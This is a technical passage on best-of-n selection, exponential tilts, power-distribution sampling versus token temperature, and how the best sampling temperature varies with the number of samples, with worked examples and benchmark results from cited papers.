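The match is much closer if we measure actions by their quantiles instead of their utilities. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch asked which policy has the highest win rate against the base policy at a given KL divergence. With continuous scores, the win rate equals the policy's average quantile. The problem is therefore the usual KL-penalised one with the quantile as the reward, and the solution is an exponential tilt:

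new density = base density × exp(c × F) / normaliser.

Its win rate is 1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c. The table compares it with best-of-n at the same divergence.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% | 4.92 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% | 11.05 |

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that the difference is largest at n = 2, but still under one percentage point. They also consider it an advantage that best-of-n limits the divergence through n alone, since estimating a language model's KL divergence from samples can be very difficult.

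The two policies are close because best-of-n is a tilt by log F, and log F is nearly equal to F − 1 when F is close to 1. They differ more for low-ranked actions. At the 10th percentile, best-of-4 multiplies the density by 0.004, while the optimal tilt multiplies it by 0.06. At the top, the factors are 4 and 4.95.

The strength c is close to n + 1 once n is moderately large. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) uses a tilt of this kind to train models whose outputs will later go through best-of-n selection, because the exact selection step is not differentiable and so is hard to train through. The paper also reports that the tilt strength is roughly proportional to n when n is large.

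Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, also performs almost as well as the optimal tilt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows this numerically for uniform scores.

The constant c is an inverse temperature on the quantile scale. It converts to a single inverse temperature for utility only if the base policy spreads its probability evenly over a bounded range of utilities. For example, if the utilities run evenly from 0 to 10 and β = 0, best-of-100 has a β_eff of about 10.1.

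## Can best-of-n stand in for a lower temperature when the action is a long text?

A language model's action is a whole text, but its temperature setting acts on one token at a time, so lowering that setting is generally not the same as lowering the temperature of the policy over whole texts. Best-of-n selection compares whole texts, and if the score is the model's own likelihood, it favours the same outputs as a lower temperature over texts. But the number of samples required for a fixed amount of sharpening grows exponentially with the length of the text.

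### Token temperature and the power distribution

The probability p(x) of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. At token temperature 1/α, the model raises its next-token probabilities to the power α and renormalises them at every step. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each whole text to the power α and renormalises once:

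p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z_α,

where Z_α is the sum of p(y)^α over all texts y. If we treat log p(x) as the utility of a text, the model is a softmax policy at β = 1, and the power distribution is the softmax policy at β = α.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token is not equivalent to lowering it over whole texts, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, and B has two equally likely ones. The model can therefore write three texts, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

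| Text | Base model | Token temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 | Best-of-4 by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16.5% | 61.2% | 87.0% |
| B, first continuation | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| B, second continuation | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% | 6.5% |

The most likely text starts with A and has probability 0.4, but the most likely first token is B, whose probability of 0.6 is split equally between two texts. With α = 4, token temperature gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so it favours B. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B only 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it favours A. In general, token temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts that start with a token and then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α before adding.

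Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a single correction factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token t is proportional to

p(t)^α × ζ(t),

where ζ(t) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow t. The first factor is the token-temperature rule. The second is 1 if t settles the rest of the text and falls as the continuation becomes more uncertain. In the example, ζ is 1 for A and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 1/8 for B. On the last token there is nothing left to follow, so the two procedures agree. They also agree whenever ζ is the same for every candidate token, as it is when tokens are independent of one another.

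The correction can be very large. Karan and Du compare a token that has one continuation with a token whose probability divides evenly among N continuations. The power distribution favours the first token even if the second is up to N^(1 − 1/α) times as likely. That limit is about 178 when N = 1,000 and α = 4. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note that the token-temperature and power distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens. For example, if B had 1,000 equally likely continuations and α were 10, A would have a probability of 1.7% under token temperature and almost 100% under the power distribution.

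Karan and Du argue that the correction helps with reasoning because a wrong early step can look likely on average yet lead only to unlikely continuations.

### Best-of-n with the model's own likelihood

Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. Their main example is best-of-n selection scored by log p(x), the model's own utility.

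In the two-step example, best-of-4 returns A 87.0% of the time. The two B texts tie, so the result is exactly a power distribution, with α of about 9.0. No token temperature gives this result, because any temperature below 1 lowers A's probability below 40% and an infinite temperature raises it only to 50%.

At token temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most likely next token. Huang and colleagues proved that greedy decoding finds the most likely text if that text is unique and has probability above 1/2, but may miss it otherwise. In the example, A has only 40%, and greedy decoding chooses B. Best-of-2 already raises A to 64%, so a model trained to imitate best-of-2 perfectly would return A under greedy decoding.

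Huang and colleagues tested whether likely texts are also good ones by sampling seven language models on six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, up to 50 times per question at token temperature 1. Choosing the most likely sample was more accurate than drawing once for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in only some combinations, including at least one for each model and at least one for each task. Most of the gains came within the first 10 or 20 samples. They also trained models on best-of-50 outputs. Relative to greedy decoding of the original model, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on a set of competition mathematics problems but by only 2% on grade-school problems.

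Scoring by likelihood systematically favours short texts, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. Huang and colleagues found that this bias sometimes made accuracy fall as n grew. When GPT-3.5 answered grade-school mathematics problems, selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning steps.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens often makes best-of-n selection more accurate. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) sampled from the base model Qwen2.5-7B at token temperature 0.25. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a single sample was correct 63.1% of the time. Selecting by total log-probability gave 62.6%, and selecting by the average per token gave 67.2%. However, the power distribution uses the total log-probability as its utility, so selecting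 by the average is a worse stand-in for a lower temperature over texts, even though it performed better.

### How closely best-of-n approaches a tilt for long texts

For a single choice, best-of-n matches an exponential tilt exactly only for special score distributions. For long texts, the match improves when measured by divergence per token. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a text of m independent tokens whose score is the sum of the token scores. Let δ be the KL divergence per token between a tilted policy and the base policy. If n = exp(mδ), the divergence from the best-of-n policy to the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

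It takes about exp(mδ) draws from the base policy to find a text that is typical of the tilted policy. Such a text contains each token with a certain frequency, and the probability that one draw from the base policy has those frequencies is roughly exp(−mδ).

First, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n, which here equals mδ, the tilted policy's divergence from the base. Next, Yang and colleagues show that the token frequencies in the winning text converge to those of the tilted policy, so the two policies have the same average score per token in the limit. Finally, they prove that if a policy diverges from the base no more than the tilted policy does, and its mean score is at most ε lower, then its divergence from the tilted policy is at most λε, where λ is the tilt strength. Since ε grows more slowly than m, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the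 tilted policy vanishes.

The total divergence need not vanish, because selection also makes the tokens dependent on one another, which tilting does not. In an example by Yang and colleagues, best-of-2 chooses between two-token texts, and the highest-scoring token appears in any given position 33.4% of the time. It appears in both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with the 11.2% expected if the positions were independent.

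Tokens in real language are not independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov texts, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and to scores that are sums of terms that each depend on neighbouring steps. The log-probability of a text has this form, but a score for whether the final answer is correct generally does not. At each step, the tilted policy for a Markov text includes a factor for the weighted sum over all possible continuations. For likelihood scores, this is the ζ of Ji and colleagues. Token temperature omits this factor, but best-of-n reproduces it in the limit because it ranks finished texts.

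### How the sample cost grows with length

Suppose each token is one of two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, independently of the others. The power distribution with α = 2 changes these to 0.49/0.58 = 0.845 and 0.155. Because the tokens are independent, setting the token temperature to 1/2 has exactly the same effect and takes a single pass. The KL divergence is

0.845 × log(0.845/0.7) + 0.155 × log(0.155/0.3) = 0.057 nats per token.

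The second column of the table gives exp(mδ), the number of samples in the theorem, for the same amount of sharpening. The third gives the average number of draws for Ortega and colleagues' exact rejection sampling, applied to whole texts. The last gives the α at which the power distribution has the same mean log-probability as best-of-n with n = 64.

| Tokens | Best-of-n samples for α = 2 | Rejection sampling draws for α = 2 | α matched by best-of-64 |
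|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 286 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁸¹ | 1.2 |

The theorem describes a limit, and its sample counts are somewhat low for short texts. At 100 tokens, a text from the power distribution contains an average of 84.5 of the more likely tokens. Best-of-286 averages 82.5, and matching the power distribution's average takes about 1,460 samples. Even then, the number of likely tokens varies less under best-of-n, with a standard deviation of 1.4 compared with 3.6 under the power distribution.

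With a fixed n, selection has less effect on each token as the text gets longer. Best-of-64 can move the policy by at most 3.17 nats in total. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.003 nats per token, which in this example is like lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.84.

For α = 2, rejection sampling accepts a text with probability p(x) divided by the probability of the most likely text. It needs (0.7/0.58)^m draws on average, because its acceptance rate depends on the most likely text, whose probability rises by the largest factor. Best-of-n needs far fewer draws because the number it needs depends on the log of the factor by which each text's probability rises, averaged over typical outputs.

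Always returning the most likely text is even harder. In the 100-token example, that text has probability 0.7¹⁰⁰, so best-of-n needs about 9 × 10¹⁵ samples for a 95% chance of finding it. Greedy decoding finds it in one pass here, but only because the tokens are independent. For general language models, Huang and colleagues point out that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case.

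Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for methods that learn to produce the most likely response only by drawing samples and checking their likelihoods. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely response to a prompt. This average can be exponential in the length of the text. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can avoid needing exponentially many samples if the models have enough structure, which they prove for a simple family of softmax models.

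Real texts may need fewer samples than the example, because a language model is often nearly certain of the next token. If only one token in ten were a 0.7/0.3 choice and the rest were fixed, a text of 1,000 tokens would need as many samples as 100 tokens do in the table. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain choices.

### Selecting block by block

Selecting repeatedly during generation avoids the need for exponentially many drafts. The model generates several versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the most likely one and continues from there. With the independent 0.7/0.3 tokens, best-of-4 on each block of ten tokens gives about the same average score as the power distribution with α = 1.98. A text of 1,000 tokens then requires generating 4,000 tokens, instead of about 10²⁴ complete drafts.

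This works so well only because the tokens are independent. In the two-step example, selecting after the first token gives the wrong result. Best-of-4 on that token picks A only if all four draws are A, which happens 2.6% of the time. Selecting among finished texts picks A 87.0% of the time. Blockwise selection uses only the likelihood so far, so it ignores what comes later, as token temperature does. Longer blocks reduce this problem but require more samples.

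Talwar and colleagues tested a version of blockwise selection that runs 16 drafts in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four drafts with the highest log-probability and copies them to get back to 16. They compared it with ordinary best-of-n, ranked by average log-probability per token, on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH500, whole texts | MATH500, blockwise | GPQA, whole texts | GPQA, blockwise |
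|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.2% | 70.0% | 32.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0% | 76.9% | 36.5% | 32.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 43.8% | 45.6% | 28.7% | 26.5% |

Selecting in blocks helped two of the three models on mathematics and hurt all three on science. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the blocks, because block selection used total log-probability as its score and whole-text selection used the average.

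### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du aimed to sample from the power distribution itself, without best-of-n. Their method starts with a draft, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the likelihoods of both versions. This is a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only ratios of probabilities are available. With enough rewrites, the output follows the power distribution. To limit computation, they build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after adding each block.

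For a fixed number of attempts per block, the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the text's length. For answers of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH500, the total came to 8.84 times that of ordinary sampling. This is practical, but ten attempts per block may be far too few, because such algorithms can take exponentially many steps to converge.

Karan and Du used α = 4 and compared the results with plain sampling, sampling at a low token temperature, and a model they trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

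| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low token temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
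| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat the low token temperature in all six of these comparisons, and roughly matched or beat GRPO without training. However, in five of the six, most of the improvement over plain sampling came from the low token temperature, which takes no extra compute. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the low temperature added 19.4 points and power sampling added a further 5.8.

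Ji and colleagues later made the method faster by estimating the factor ζ directly. For each promising next token, their algorithm generates a few continuations, raises their likelihoods to the power α − 1, and uses the average of the results to correct the token-temperature probabilities. They report that this cuts waiting time more than tenfold compared with Metropolis–Hastings sampling while keeping the gains in accuracy.

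Zhou and colleagues kept Metropolis–Hastings but changed where the rewriting starts. A mathematical proof may contain only a few real decisions, such as whether to argue by induction or contradiction, and a random position usually falls in the routine steps between them. Their method favours positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. When they restarted answers to MATH500 problems at such positions, 63% of the new final answers were distinct, compared with 47% at positions with little or no jump. In a simplified tree model of reasoning, they proved that the number of rewriting steps needed grows with the number of decisions under the new method, but can grow with the length of the text under the original.

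Across five models and four benchmarks, the method of Zhou and colleagues had the best or joint best score in 19 of 20 cases, though several of its leads were only 0.1 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 71.9%, compared with 67.4% for random positions and 62.3% for a low token temperature. They also compared it with best-of-n, which generated roughly the same number of tokens and selected the sample with the highest average log-likelihood. Their method won all six comparisons when best-of-n sampled at the ordinary temperature and five of six when it sampled at a low one. Revising a draft therefore seems to use tokens more efficiently than drawing complete new ones, as we would expect if the number of samples best-of-n needs rises steeply with length.

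### Whether the samplers reach their target

In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that these samplers do not draw from the power distribution and that their gains come from something close to best-of-n selection.

In Karan and Du's method, a new version of a block can differ from the old one by tens of nats in log-likelihood. When a gap that large is multiplied by α = 4, the algorithm almost always keeps the more likely version and rarely moves away from it. Ji and colleagues' method averages likelihoods that vary so widely that the best continuation dominates the average.

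Talwar and colleagues found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a method by Azizi and colleagues that develops many drafts in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the largest weights. In a run with 64 drafts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the drafts were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, all the drafts came from only six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed the likelihood of the outputs, although it should change the power distribution considerably.

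Ordinary best-of-n, with samples ranked by average log-probability, recovered much of Power-SMC's gain over a low token temperature. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best-of-n scored 77.0%, Power-SMC 76.9%, and low temperature 75.4%. With the base Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-n closed a little over half of the gap between low temperature (63.1%) and Power-SMC (70.6%).

To test the power distribution more directly, Talwar and colleagues trained models to imitate it. Raising α during training increased the likelihood of the outputs, as it should. The effect on accuracy depended on the model:

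- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method for that model.
- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained about two points over a low token temperature on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA.
- The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, so Talwar and colleagues reported no score.

The collapse suggests that part of the samplers' success comes from failing to sample accurately from the true power distribution, since that distribution shares the bias towards short texts. Karan and Du's results on MATH500 fit this explanation, as their outputs averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600.

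### More probability on correct texts, but worse answers

A sharper distribution over texts can also give a worse distribution over answers. Suppose text A in the two-step example contains a wrong answer, and the two B texts are different derivations of the right one. The base model then gives the right answer 60% of the time. Token temperature 1/4 raises this to 83.5%, but the power distribution with α = 4 lowers it to 38.8%, and best-of-4 by likelihood to 13.0%. The last two methods favor the wrong answer because the right answer's probability is divided between two texts.

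Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect with majority voting, which draws several texts and returns the most common final answer. They drew eight texts per problem from each of three models and compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each text by p(x)³, which corresponds to the power distribution with α = 4. Programming problems have no single final answer to count, so for those they applied the same weights in a method that picks the most representative program.

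The weighted version did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 18.5 percentage points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nvidia's Nemotron-4B on olympiad-style mathematics. In one representative setting, the weights raised the average probability of a correct text from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the leading wrong answer gained even more, so the right answer's average lead over it fell from 13.2 points to −7.2.

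These results come from reweighting eight samples from the base model, not from drawing fresh samples from the power distribution. A text 2 nats more likely than another gets about 400 times the weight, so the most likely text can easily outweigh the other seven combined. The procedure is then close to best-of-8 by likelihood. It beat a single draw in seven of the nine settings and did worse mainly against voting, which uses all eight samples.

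A fixed α also changes the policy much more on some problems than on others, because the KL divergence of a tilt depends on the variance of the score. Here the score is the log-likelihood, and its variance is usually larger for long, uncertain answers. Best-of-n with a fixed n instead puts the same upper limit on the divergence for every problem, so the equivalent α varies between problems.

Yang, Sun and Ma's remedy brings the weighted vote closer to best-of-n in this respect. It weights each text by its likelihood rank among the eight samples, and caps the weight near the top so that no single text dominates. The new weights beat the ordinary vote in five of the nine settings, tied in one, and lost by at most 1.0 percentage points in the other three.

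## Should the samples be drawn at a low or a high temperature?

Best-of-n requires choosing both the number of samples and the temperature at which the base policy draws them. A lower temperature is always better if the score is the policy's own utility, but if the score comes from outside, lowering the temperature can keep the highest-scoring action out of the samples.

### When the score is the policy's own utility

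Lowering the temperature makes best-of-n more likely to find the top action. As β rises, the log-probability of each action in a softmax policy changes at a rate equal to the action's utility minus the policy's mean utility. The top action's utility is always above the mean, so its probability always rises. The rest of the distribution improves too, because for every action below the top, cooling lowers the probability of drawing that action or a worse one. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, best-of-4 picks the top action 98.74% of the time at β = 1 and 99.97% at β = 2.

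At temperature zero, a single draw always returns the top action, so extra samples add nothing. Drawing several samples is useful only if nobody can lower the temperature directly. That may be the case for a person who chooses noisily, and it is for long texts, because the token temperature is not the temperature over whole texts.

### When the score comes from outside

Suppose a model chooses among 52 actions: a tempting wrong one with logit 2, the right one with logit 1, and fifty useless ones with logit −3 each. A logit is an action's log-weight before the temperature comes in, so the softmax formula gives the right action's probability at temperature T as

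p(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(1/T) + 50 × exp(−4/T)).

The term exp(1/T) is the weight of the wrong action relative to the right one, and it grows rapidly as T falls. The last term is the combined weight of the useless actions, also relative to the right one, and it grows as T rises. The table is for a perfect scorer, which picks the right action whenever it is among the samples.

| T | Wrong action | Right action | Useless actions | Best-of-16 success | n for 95% success |
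|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% | 0.07% | about 66,000 |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 24 |
| 0.94 | 62.6% | 21.7% | 15.7% | 98.0% | 13 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 10.6% | 71.9% | 83.4% | 27 |

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, derives the rate at which log p changes with T. In this example, that rate is the policy's mean logit minus the right action's logit, all divided by T². Raising T therefore increases p as long as the mean logit is above the right action's logit. The mean starts near 2 at low temperatures and falls to 1, the right action's logit, at the best temperature, T = 5/ln 200, or about 0.94.

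Drawing more samples widens the range of temperatures that work well. With 16 samples, best-of-n selection succeeds at least 95% of the time at any temperature from 0.64 to 1.39. With 64 samples, that range is 0.33 to about 4.3.

### One question or many

The best temperature in this example is 0.94 for every n, because 1 − (1 − p)^n always increases with p. In experiments, however, the best temperature regularly rises with n. Jeong cites an early case, OpenAI's code model Codex, whose best temperature was about 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred.

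Slocum and colleagues pointed out that both can be true, since benchmarks average over many questions. To see how this works, add an easy question to the example, with the logits of the right and wrong actions swapped. Its right action has the highest logit, so cooling always helps. The best single temperature for the two questions together now depends on n:

| n | Best temperature | Average success at that temperature |
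|---|---|---|
| 1 | as low as possible | 50% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 99% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always solves the easy question and never solves the hard one, so the average stays at 50% however many samples it draws. At 0.94, a single sample succeeds only 42% of the time on average, but with 16 samples the model almost never misses the easy question, so a lower single-sample success rate on it makes little difference. A small change in the single-sample success rate p changes the success rate of best-of-n by n(1 − p)^(n−1) times as much. At n = 16 and T = 0.94, this factor is 0.41 for the hard question and 0.000006 for the easy one.

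Slocum and colleagues also offered a more general explanation. They argued that heating makes success rates vary more across questions, and that this variation helps because 1 − (1 − p)^n is concave. Jeong notes that concavity has the opposite effect. If the mean of p stays the same, spreading out its values can only lower the average of a concave function.

Jeong gives two conditions that together ensure the best temperature does not fall as n grows. First, raising the temperature must increase the success rate proportionally more, or reduce it less, on questions with lower success rates. Second, average success must have a single peak in temperature for each n.

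Without the first condition, the best temperature can fall as the number of samples n grows. In one of Jeong's examples, a fifth of the questions have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6t and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6t, where t is a temperature between 0 and 1. With one sample the best t is 1, which suits the majority but leaves the minority with a success rate of only 10%. A lower temperature is therefore better when more samples are drawn. The best t is 0.72 for three samples and approaches 0.42 for very large n, where both groups have the same success rate.

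Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, ask what the best sampling distribution would be if temperature were not the only control. Without constraints, that distribution would put all its probability on one correct output, so they require a minimum amount of randomness and a minimum average likelihood under the model. The optimal rule multiplies each token's probability by a factor that favours partial texts likely to end in a correct answer, then applies a temperature. For fixed constraints, the rule does not depend on n. The best temperature rises with n only if the required randomness also rises, which they prove for one way of increasing it.

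Ordinary temperature sampling is close to this optimum if the model's average log-probability per token rises linearly with correctness and the choice of token has little effect on what can follow. This resembles the case where the score is the policy's own utility, except that the temperature cannot be zero because some randomness is required.

### Measured temperature profiles

Orly and colleagues measured how often models solve individual questions at different temperatures. They tested four open-weight models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B) on questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about what people believe about one another's beliefs. The temperatures ran from 0.075 to 4.2, with 16 to 38 settings for each model and benchmark. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each setting,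 and the whole experiment took about 14,000 GPU-hours. They left out questions whose success rate at the best temperature was below 0.1% or, on Hi-ToM, at least 30%.

A model at temperature zero always gives the same answer, so its success rate on a question there is either 0 or 1. The profiles that started at 1 declined as the temperature rose, while those that started at 0 rose to a peak and then declined. The easy and hard questions in the example above have these two shapes. Many easy questions of the second kind peaked at a temperature very close to zero, where a little randomness was enough to change a wrong first choice.

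The curve-fitting method assumed a single peak, so the fitted curves alone are weak evidence that there is only one. But Orly and colleagues report that very few questions departed from this pattern, and that statistical error could explain most of the departures.

The best temperature was usually higher for harder questions. The table gives its average for the easiest and hardest questions, excluding questions where it was 0.1 or below.

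| Model | MATH-500, easiest to hardest | Hi-ToM, easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.93 to 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.49 to 0.70 | 1.17 to 1.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.14 to 0.99 | 1.89 to 3.19 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.61 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 1.52 |

On LiveCodeBench the rise was gentle for all four models. Individual questions varied widely around these averages.

Since a larger n brings harder questions into play, the best temperature for a whole benchmark tends to rise with n. For Mistral on the 359 LiveCodeBench questions in the analysis, the share solved was:

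| n | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | Spread over 16 temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 16.6% |
| 16 | 26.6% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 32.7% | 55.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 50.9% | 67.8% |
| 512 | 37.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

When n is 512, a temperature of 0.3, the best for one sample, solves 23 percentage points fewer questions than 1.0 does. However, Qwen3-0.6B did best at 0.7 on the same benchmark with both one sample and 1,024, so the best temperature doesn't always change with n. *CarBoN* (2025), which describes a separate method that learns its sampling temperatures, reports that they rise with both problem difficulty and n.

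### Mixing temperatures

If questions have different best temperatures, it seems natural to draw some samples at a low temperature and some at a high one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures. When they ran Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved no more problems with 13,312 samples at one temperature than with 1,024. Varying the temperature improved the result by 6.67%, which would be two problems.

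Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide n samples among the temperatures they tested. For each fixed temperature, this optimal mixture did about 10% better for at least some n. Most of this advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to n. On held-out LiveCodeBench questions, the optimal mixture's solve rate was never more than one percentage point above the tuned temperature's. An even spread over all temperatures usually did worse than a tuned single temperature, as the last column of the table shows, but it is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical.

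A simple case explains why mixing gains so little. Suppose two hard questions peak at different temperatures, each with success rate P, and both have success rate C at a temperature in between. Drawing half the samples at each peak gives about nP/2 expected successes per question, if we ignore the rare success at the other question's peak. Drawing all of them at the compromise temperature gives nC. Splitting is better only if P is more than twice C. (If the profiles are bell-shaped and we count those rare successes, P has to be more than 1.65 times C.)

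Questions of similar hardness rarely differ that much. On Hi-ToM, each level of hardness had a temperature at which at least 83% of the questions reached at least half their peak success rate. For the hardest MATH-500 questions, that share fell to between one-third and two-thirds, depending on the model. Questions whose hardness is far below or above n hardly affect the choice, so one temperature suited to questions of hardness near n is usually enough.

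The findings on AIME may not conflict with this. Wu and colleagues studied problems that a model had failed to solve in more than a thousand attempts at one temperature. Orly and colleagues excluded questions with a best success rate below one in a thousand and used n no higher than 1,024. Mixing temperatures may help more with such hard problems, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence.

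A temperature tuned on one set of questions also transfers well to others. Orly and colleagues took the best temperature for each full benchmark and applied it to parts of that benchmark, such as a single subject or difficulty level. Doing so lost 10% or more of the achievable success rate in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with n of 4 or less. However, hardness was a poor guide to the best temperature for these parts. When a part was harder or easier than the whole and had a different best temperature, the difference was in the expected direction in only 807 of 1,526 cases.

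### Training for diversity

Slocum and colleagues changed the model instead of the sampling temperature. They argue that the KL penalty in preference training makes models too repetitive because a single coefficient controls both how random the model is and how close it stays to the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate coefficient for each. Its effect resembles raising the temperature over whole texts. They compared it with raising the token temperature of a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method.

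They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model each way and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K problems (grade-school mathematics) and 200 MATH problems (competition mathematics). The table gives the results on the hardest problems, where a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct.

| Method | GSM8K, n = 1 | GSM8K, n = 128 | MATH, n = 1 | MATH, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, token temperature 1 | 1.43% | 48.8% | 0.86% | 28.0% |
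| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.1% | 0.85% | 30.6% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.59% | 21.7% | 0.35% | 21.3% |
| Soft Preference Learning, 1.1 | 1.24% | 58.3% | 0.78% | 29.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, 1.2 | 0.91% | 43.1% | 0.85% | 31.9% |

On problems of medium difficulty, plain DPO at temperature 1 did best at every n. Even with 128 samples, it solved 85.3% of the medium-difficulty GSM8K problems, while the better of the two Soft Preference Learning models solved 81.1%.

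Slocum and colleagues attribute part of the gain on hard problems to less repetition. With DPO, 30–40% of the 128 final answers to a problem repeated earlier ones. But when samples are independent, only the probability of a right answer matters, so repeating a wrong answer does no more harm than giving a new wrong one. The average success rates suggest a better explanation. If every hard GSM8K problem had the same success rate, 128 samples would solve 84% of them with plain DPO and 80% with Soft Preference Learning at 1.1. They actually solved 49% and 58%, so DPO's successes must have been concentrated on fewer problems.

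### Cutting off the useless options

In the worked example, high temperatures fail only because they give weight to the fifty useless actions. If we remove those actions, the right action's probability at T = 2 rises from 10.6% to 37.8%, and it approaches 50% as the temperature increases further.

A sampling rule called min-p does something similar for language models by discarding any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Orly and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-0.6B on hard Hi-ToM questions. At temperature 2, a single sample was correct 1.8% of the time without min-p and 10.4% with the best min-p setting. The best temperature without min-p gave 8.9%. With 16 samples, min-p at temperature 2 beat the best temperature without it by 7.3 percentage points. For Mistral, the difference was 6.7 points with 16 samples, but there was no detectable difference with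 1,024.

Soft Preference Learning also lost its clear advantage on hard problems when Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both it and DPO. With min-p, DPO did best on GSM8K and Soft Preference Learning did best on MATH.

### Choosing a temperature without labelled answers

Tuning a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for a way to tune it without them. They tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems using majority voting, and 13 models on 100 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark using best-of-n with unit tests as the scorer. They drew 256 samples per problem at each temperature.

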